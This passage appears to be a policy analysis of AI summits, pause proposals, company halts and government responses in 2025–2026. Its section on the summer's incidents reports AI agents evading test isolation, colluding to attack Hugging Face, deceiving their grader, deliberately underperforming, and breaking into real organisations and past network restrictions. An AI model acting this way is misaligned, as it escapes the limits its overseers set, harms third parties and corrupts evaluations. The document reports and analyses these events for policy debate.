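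Some safety work stayed on the agenda under the heading of trust. The signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. Fuelle and Lang had recommended something like this before the summit, arguing that businesses want certainty before they adopt AI and that common tests would help provide it. Such tests could also reveal dangers, but a country that uses them to choose a reliable product will not necessarily look for the abilities that would justify a pause.

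### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's report on the science of AI risk, a product of Bletchley, kept its original subject throughout. According to Science in Parliament, the new British institute was to host the experts who wrote it. The Future of Life Institute says the report is meant to give governments a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

None of the three summ declarations mentions the report that the Bletchley summit commissioned, though in Seoul the leaders said they looked forward to the final report of a UN advisory body on AI. RUSI nevertheless links the Bletchley report to the Seoul summit, writing that 100 scientists agreed there to deliver it.

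The first full edition came out a week before the Paris summit. Bengio presented it at the academic "Science Days" on 6 and 7 February, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. CSIS found him "omnipresent" at the side events afterwards. Researchers and campaigners were therefore discussing the report all over Paris, while governments ignored it in their text. This was odd because, according to RUSI, France had presented the summit as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences, where scientific assessments are supposed to inform what governments negotiate.

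The 2026 International AI Safety Report had no more influence on the New Delhi summit than the previous edition had on the Paris summit. But its finding that AI progress now depends less on large pre-training runs matters to anyone designing a pause.

The report has probably been more useful outside the summits' closing texts than in them. Governments can consult it whenever they like, and it could continue whether or not each new host shared Sunak's concerns. But nothing in the declarations requires governments even to discuss a response to its findings. If a future edition concluded that a danger had become urgent, the next host would decide whether to put it on the agenda.

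### Proposals to repair the series

The researchers who have studied the summits most closely think their design is at fault. In a January 2025 memo, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credited the early summits with achievements including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul company commitments and Bengio's report. It attributed these to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and ability to get firm commitments from governments and companies, but warned that improvised summits could not keep producing such results.

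The memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommended that the governance of advanced AI remain either the summits' sole theme or a core track. That track would mainly involve countries with significant AI capabilities and the big companies based there. A small permanent team would carry knowledge from one summit to the next, while the host kept considerable influence. The memo also discussed steering committees, multi-year plans and coordination between successive hosts as ways to set the agenda.

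Paris and New Delhi went the other way. In July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, found that the series had grown in size and participation but still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, all of which limited its long-term effect on policy. They made four proposals:

1. **Two tracks**, so that a wider public summit does not displace sustained work on frontier AI.
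2. **A more durable secretariat.**
3. **Coordinated agendas**, so that one summit takes up where the last stopped.
4. **Technical meetings** alongside the summits.

Bengio co-wrote the briefing and has a stake in the summit series paying more attention to frontier risk, but the diagnosis fits the record. France could drop the companies' follow-up because nobody else was responsible for it, and India could choose a subject that hardly overlapped with Bletchley's.

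The hosts' tastes cannot be the whole explanation, though. If they were, the agenda might sometimes have swung back towards safety, but it moved the same way three times. Seth and Sankarapu think each change of title had its own cause. Fuelle and Lang describe a much broader turn during 2025, in which Trump cancelled Biden's AI policies, the EU looked for ways to simplify its AI Act, and the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. Although a secretariat could have kept frontier risk on the programme in Paris, it had no way to make Vance sign a declaration about it.

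The two-track proposal would give the countries that build frontier AI a place to discuss limits, which any international pause would need, and would let the others work on access without competing for the same two days. But it would again exclude most of the countries that joined in New Delhi from governments' discussions of the gravest risks. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving those countries some seats in the first track or by reporting to them regularly.

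Technical meetings look the most promising of the four, because officials can hold them even when their leaders disagree. RUSI's first commentary cites the Geneva conference of 1955, where governments on both sides of the Cold War shared knowledge about civilian nuclear energy. According to RUSI, the conference drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting international forum. The network of AI safety institutes already does some of this work, though China is not known to take part in its tests.

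Others, including Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, propose moving the whole subject to the United Nations. When the two wrote, the General Assembly had already agreed to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Almost every country has a seat at the UN, which answers the complaint about exclusion, but so many members will find it harder to agree on anything that restricts a few powerful ones.

Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and Velasco and colleagues note that governments have announced hosts up to 2028. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that signed the Paris statement, promises to track how far participants keep their commitments from past and future summits. In their three declarations, governments had not assigned anyone to do this.

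## Renewed calls to slow or stop development in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners kept calling for AI development to stop while governments shifted the focus of their summits from safety to growth and access. Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter. Its members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month, then outside the Bletchley summit, and in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit. PauseAI later published the British parliamentarians' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

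PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, with no six-month limit. Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and deploy it only after establishing that it had no dangerous capabilities. The group also wants an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Meindertsma thought the Bletchley Declaration was a small first step and asked for binding treaties. His precedents were the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. They show that states can give up a technology, but those technologies had substitutes or little military value, and few governments think either is true of AI.

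### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter, also changed its demand. On 22 October 2025 it published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with a short preamble. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

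| | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Who should act | Companies first, then governments if companies fail to agree | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies governments |
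| The public's part | A reason for the pause: "unelected tech leaders" should not decide | A condition for ending the prohibition |
| What may continue | Work on existing models | Everything short of superintelligence |

The new wording avoids the complaints that the letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was unclear and that six months was too short to achieve anything. The prohibition also comes with conditions for ending it, which Finke looked for but did not find in the major treaties on dangerous technologies. But the statement does not specify who decides whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

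To comply with the 2023 letter, companies would have had to cancel their next big training runs, whereas the 2025 statement required no immediate change because no company would have called its next model a superintelligence. Developers cannot always predict a model's abilities and might discover too late that they had broken a ban on superintelligence, so such a ban needs restrictions that apply earlier. The draft treaty that researchers published in November 2025 is meant to provide them by limiting large training runs and some research. Signatories of the statement do not have to approve of such restrictions, which probably helps explain how Bannon and Rice could both sign.

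### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

A developer also took up the issue on 4 June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute (Quartz, 2026). Many readers will have seen it presented as a demand for an immediate stop, as in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), a headline CNA (2026) also used. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also describes a call on the major laboratories to slow down or pause.

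The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes a passage in which Clark and Favaro wrote that slowing AI would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and society could keep up. According to CNA's summary, a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check.

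Most of the work is therefore to make a slowdown possible. Anthropic said that its institute would study the problem with others and "take actions" to help build the systems for a credible slowdown, but the San Mateo Daily Journal noted that the company was no more specific. Anthony Aguirre had already said in September 2023 that the brakes did not yet exist.

The condition that rivals must stop too matches the policy Anthropic had adopted in February, and it drew criticism. A software commentator, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, recalls describing Anthropic's position in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. This is a fair reason to expect little from the pledge, but it does not show bad faith, since a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would also have to make its pledge conditional. Such a company can let outside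 inspectors in without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic offered to do so in September.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also reported scepticism. Better evidence came in November, after METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This supports the claim that AI is speeding up its own development but does not settle whether humans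 would lose control.

In July employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments for a verifiable slowdown. Ian Hogarth had believed in 2023 that many researchers at such companies would welcome government intervention. Fist, Khan and colleagues assess the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and conclude that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research "has empirical support". They then recommend 23 measures that they think governments would have little cause to regret.

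### The summer's incidents and the company halts

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave people a real case to study where before they had a forecast. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during a test of their hacking skills, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents looked for ways to deceive the system grading them, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances of passing in order to help the group.

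At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped some of their work. OpenAI described its August halts in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider halt in September.

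| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | To improve security and alignment after its own incidents |
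| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with software tools | Until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards | An agent got past network restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment; no incident |

The Associated Press instead linked the September halt to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. That decision held back a finished model but did not in itself stop any training.

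Each company chose these repairs for itself, but they went further than anything leading developers did in response to the 2023 letter. Most of the repairs also affected reinforcement learning, which matters more to progress than it did in 2023.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not show how he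 reached this estimate.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Slowing down made "little sense back then", he wrote, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models had become worth studying, and an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

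This argument is a good answer to the claim that researchers would have solved alignment during a pause in 2023, but a weaker answer to the open letter as a whole. Auditors, inspectors and laws take years to establish, and work on them can begin before a dangerous model exists. The Future of Life Institute asked for all three in 2023, and Amodei was still asking for them in 2026.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes to get there in three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

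1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
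2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The American government would have to exempt them from antitrust law for some of this.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. One possibility is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers barely achievable.

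A slowdown would be harder to verify than the SALT agreements were, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot see what a data centre is computing. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay appeared soon after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the danger. Infobae observes that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point, but that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. That is true, though companies can hardly agree on a pace until they can check on one another. In October, Anthropic agreed to the METR assessment that produced the November estimate.

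Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, replied "Dario is right" but did not endorse any particular measure.

According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman expects progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because monitoring and making the case that a model is safe take substantial resources. He thinks this is worthwhile, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had also said it would push for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman, who had criticized the 2023 letter as vague, now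 accepted the principle of slowing or stopping development but had not named a threshold for doing so.

### The two essays of 30 November

Amodei published a second part on 30 November 2026. Some reports of it confused delaying a model's release, which keeps a finished model from customers, with delaying pretraining, which means the next model does not yet exist. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* begins by saying that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model, but later correctly describes a delay to pretraining. Anthropic was doing both. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* lists the pretraining delay separately from a pause in general releases of new frontier models and a postponement of the full internal use of one model.

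Readers can just as easily confuse what Anthropic is doing with what Amodei wants Congress to impose on every developer at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of his proposals.

| | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei asks Congress to require |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new model | Pretraining moved from November to January | A risk assessment before training begins, and another before internal use |
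| Using a new model to build its successor | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend |
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Models that are too dangerous | A pause in general releases, which Anthropic can end | Power for the authorities to block training, internal use or release |

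Anthropic wanted the six-week delay so it could better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and began requiring specially restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Amodei said the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay will continue if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted they would make up for only part of the lost time.

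Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race between the leading American companies. He puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, so even if Chinese developers gained a day for every day of delay, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. That loss is real but bearable, which weakens the argument that any delay would let China win the race.

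For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This gives human researchers time to study the model before it helps shape the next one. They may use it for security and safety research during the wait if they have found it safe to use internally. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

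Suppose that a company builds a better model every 120 days and needs the newest model for all its research on the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75%, to between 180 and 210 days. The 120-day figure is invented, and the true effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Still, Anthropic's experiment would slow development much less than the law its chief executive wants. Reuters interpreted the difference as a sign of investors' pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors.

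Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would notice that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful because the argument about authoritarian states would not apply in that case, and Amodei would have to rely on the benefits and his confidence in safety.

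A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. UA.News describes the proposed limits as flexible. The proposal is more like a cap on capability, whereas Amodei had asked for a limit on the speed of development. This put Altman and Brockman closer than Amodei to the statement of October 2025, although its signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence and Altman and Brockman were discussing how capable it should become.

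### Opposition, and the suspicion of self-interest

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported in September that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security, and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. ABC News reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that they could not keep their products safe on their own.

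Meta's delay and the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can act alone. But Hugging Face was the victim of another company's test, and no precaution at Meta would have prevented that. Zuckerberg's argument works only if every frontier developer is as careful as he says Meta was.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had attacked Amodei's outlook well before the calls for pacing. At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Fortune reported, he said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. Huang thought that AI had to be developed in the open to be safe. Openness does let more people look for faults, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Huang also has a large commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips. Amodei supports three bills that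 would tighten export controls, including one that would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

Anthropic's critics also accuse it of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening the public to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient for Anthropic's opponents. He judged that Clark and Amodei were "not faking it" in substance and saw a real philosophical divide about the technology. Liron Shapira, a critic of the company, agreed that its employees were sincere but complained that when a safety-minded company builds AI, it makes doing so seem acceptable for anyone.

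The timing has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's commentary notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before its June proposal. The November essay came 11 days after the shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% the day it was published. Investors did not panic, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as a major index added them, according to Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company.

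Tech Trenches raises a better objection: outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see training begin. Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It also kept releasing paid products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models on 9 November.

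Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Mowshowitz believes that it really did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates in future if they have the access that Amodei promised. Mowshowitz thinks they have had less access than that so far, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

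Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on the rule. A compulsory wait would probably hurt the leader most, because it would have to put aside the best model while its followers kept learning from its earlier work. Safety standards with a high fixed cost would favour companies that are already rich, as Vance argued in Paris. Export controls would help every American developer against Chinese ones, and OpenAI supports the same three bills. But some of what Amodei wants would clearly cost Anthropic money or limit its freedom, and a company looking only for comfortable federal rules would oppose it. He says that companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause by carelessness, and that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress.

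### Those who want development to stop

Amodei's proposals did not satisfy people who wanted an outright ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, whereas the October 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition. Both proposals face the same practical problem, since a regulator would have to recognise such a system before anyone had built it.

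Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn told the BBC that he wanted a global moratorium on training new AI models, the Hindustan Times reported. He had backed the 2023 letter mainly to raise the alarm, but now he wanted an actual halt. He said that governments were more aware of the danger but still "nowhere", and that without action he expected human extinction in the next few years.

Tallinn and Amodei are worried about the same loop, in which each model helps to build a stronger one. Amodei would make developers wait before each new round, while Tallinn would stop the process altogether. As reported, Tallinn's moratorium has no threshold like the one the 2023 letter set at GPT-4, so it would avoid the argument over which models count but would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Like any worldwide halt, it would require inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. His forecast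 of extinction is far more confident than the evidence from the summer's incidents justifies. But Tallinn is a prominent investor in Anthropic and would probably lose a great deal of money if training new models were banned, so commercial advantage is unlikely to explain his demand.

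## What governments did in the autumn of 2026

Governments took five main steps between 21 September and 23 November 2026, after the summer's incidents and while company heads were asking for a slower pace. Norway and Finland issued a call for control of frontier models. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and Donald Trump signed an accord with six American companies. France gathered signatures for a second call, and the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown. None of these steps limits training or requires anyone to stop it.

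News reports give different numbers of signatories, mainly because both calls stayed open for more signatures. Some reports also count people where others count countries, or count everyone who attended a meeting.

| | Main demands | Who signed | Legal force | Slowing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | Testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at first; 32 and the Commission by 20 November | None | States would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, with no duty to act |
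| US-China dialogue, 25 September | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | The two governments, in separate statements | No binding terms announced | No limit announced |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Trump and six companies | None | Nothing |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Independent evaluation, incident alerts, clearer responsibilities | Six countries and ten companies at first; 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | None | Developers promise a way to switch models off, but no condition for using it |
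| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | A risk management framework within a year, and more AI capacity for poorer countries | A call by the hosts; no published list of supporting states | None | Nothing specific |

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, published their call as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that they were responding to concerns voiced by people at AI companies. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cites recent cases in which AI systems got round the safeguards in tests and broke into real systems, and then asks for three things:

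1. Companies should develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

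The leaders addressed the first demand to companies and did not promise to pass a law, although only a law can make testing mandatory.

Their third demand is more ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the Future of Life Institute had done in 2023, but the call leaves open what the new body would verify and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, what the thresholds would be. When a model crossed a threshold, states would only have to meet. Still, this is the only one of the five steps that ties government action to what a model can do, and any agreement to halt under stated conditions would need such a link.

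The original list has 22 names, as Hindustan Times reports. Two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen's, for the European Commission, so the list represents 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments best placed to impose a pause had not even endorsed exploring an institution.

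Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the leaders had misread the problem. He said society was losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to use existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. He is right that this would be quicker, and it would also give companies a strong reason to slow down on their own when they could not contain a model. But prosecutors usually act after the harm, which is little help if the harm is very large, and European law cannot easily reach a training run in California or China.

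### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in September. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", but China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

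The incident channel, which the Berliner Zeitung calls a hotline in a headline, could be useful without any agreement about pace. Suppose agents in an American test broke into a Chinese network, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials could use the channel to ask whether the American government had ordered the attack. Without it, they would have to work that out themselves, and a wrong guess could be dangerous.

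Verifying a halt would take far more than a safety channel. Each government learns through such a channel only what the other chooses to tell it, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors would need to see what the other side's data centres were doing. Neither government announced a limit on training. The day after the American announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

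The dialogue still deserves more weight than its thin content suggests, because an international halt would need both governments, and each of the other four steps lacks at least one of them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

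- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls independently.
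- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This improves on the companies' 2023 pledges in one respect. The detailed testing promises in those pledges covered major public releases, while the new controls also apply during training, when a dangerous model can already do damage, as the summer had shown. Yet none of the four layers includes a government official. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not establish a common auditor or choose a testing method. If an auditor reports that the controls have failed, the company has promised to fix them but may keep training in the meantime. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 had at least promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits.

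The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the four promises add little to what frontier companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had just agreed to admit embedded evaluators. The center is more interested in the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. This could be the most important part of the accord if the government treats the accord as the antitrust waiver that Amodei had asked for.

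The companies would be unwise to rely on the voluntary text for antitrust protection, because it cannot change the Sherman Act, even with a president's signature. Private parties, as well as the government, can sue under that act. According to the Center for AI Safety, one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to offer worse products and improve them more slowly. Meetings about auditing would be fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to train more slowly would still look like a limit on output.

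Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, called the accord a "significant positive step". He and Amodei could both sign it because it contains no commitments on a slowdown, the issue on which they disagree.

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought voluntary commitments inadequate. In an open letter on 13 October, reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they asked developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may well be right, but containment standards are a remedy for engineering failures, so his view does not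 count against the main proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, although the Commission president had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

### Why Trump accepted audits and refused a slowdown

On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Earlier in September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He had also called claims about AI risk a "hoax", according to the Center for AI Safety.

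His administration's main argument was that the United States led in technology and that a slowdown would give up this advantage. JD Vance had made the same case in Paris in 2025. In a statement issued with the accord, the White House praised the United States for "once again pushing the technological frontier forward" and credited its companies, research institutions and culture of innovation.

Audits of this kind need not conflict with that aim. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal, each company has to make its own technology safe and earn people's trust. A company that finds a fault early may sell more of its product, and it still decides how fast to go. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He could therefore support the controls without accepting Amodei's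 claim that the pace itself is dangerous.

The accord is harder to reconcile with the word "hoax", because it provides for independent auditors to look for biological and cyber risks. In June Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, which Crowell & Moring links to fears about the models' hacking abilities. The administration seems to have accepted that particular models can malfunction or help criminals, but rejected the idea that this justifies a slower pace. That position is consistent as long as companies can repair their models as fast as they improve them. OpenAI had paused work that summer because it could not, and the accord has no rule for a company in the same position that decides to carry on.

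The accord's name is misleading to anyone who followed the argument over a ban. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In White House texts the term therefore covers AI in general, whereas the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement in 2025 meant only systems that far surpass humans.

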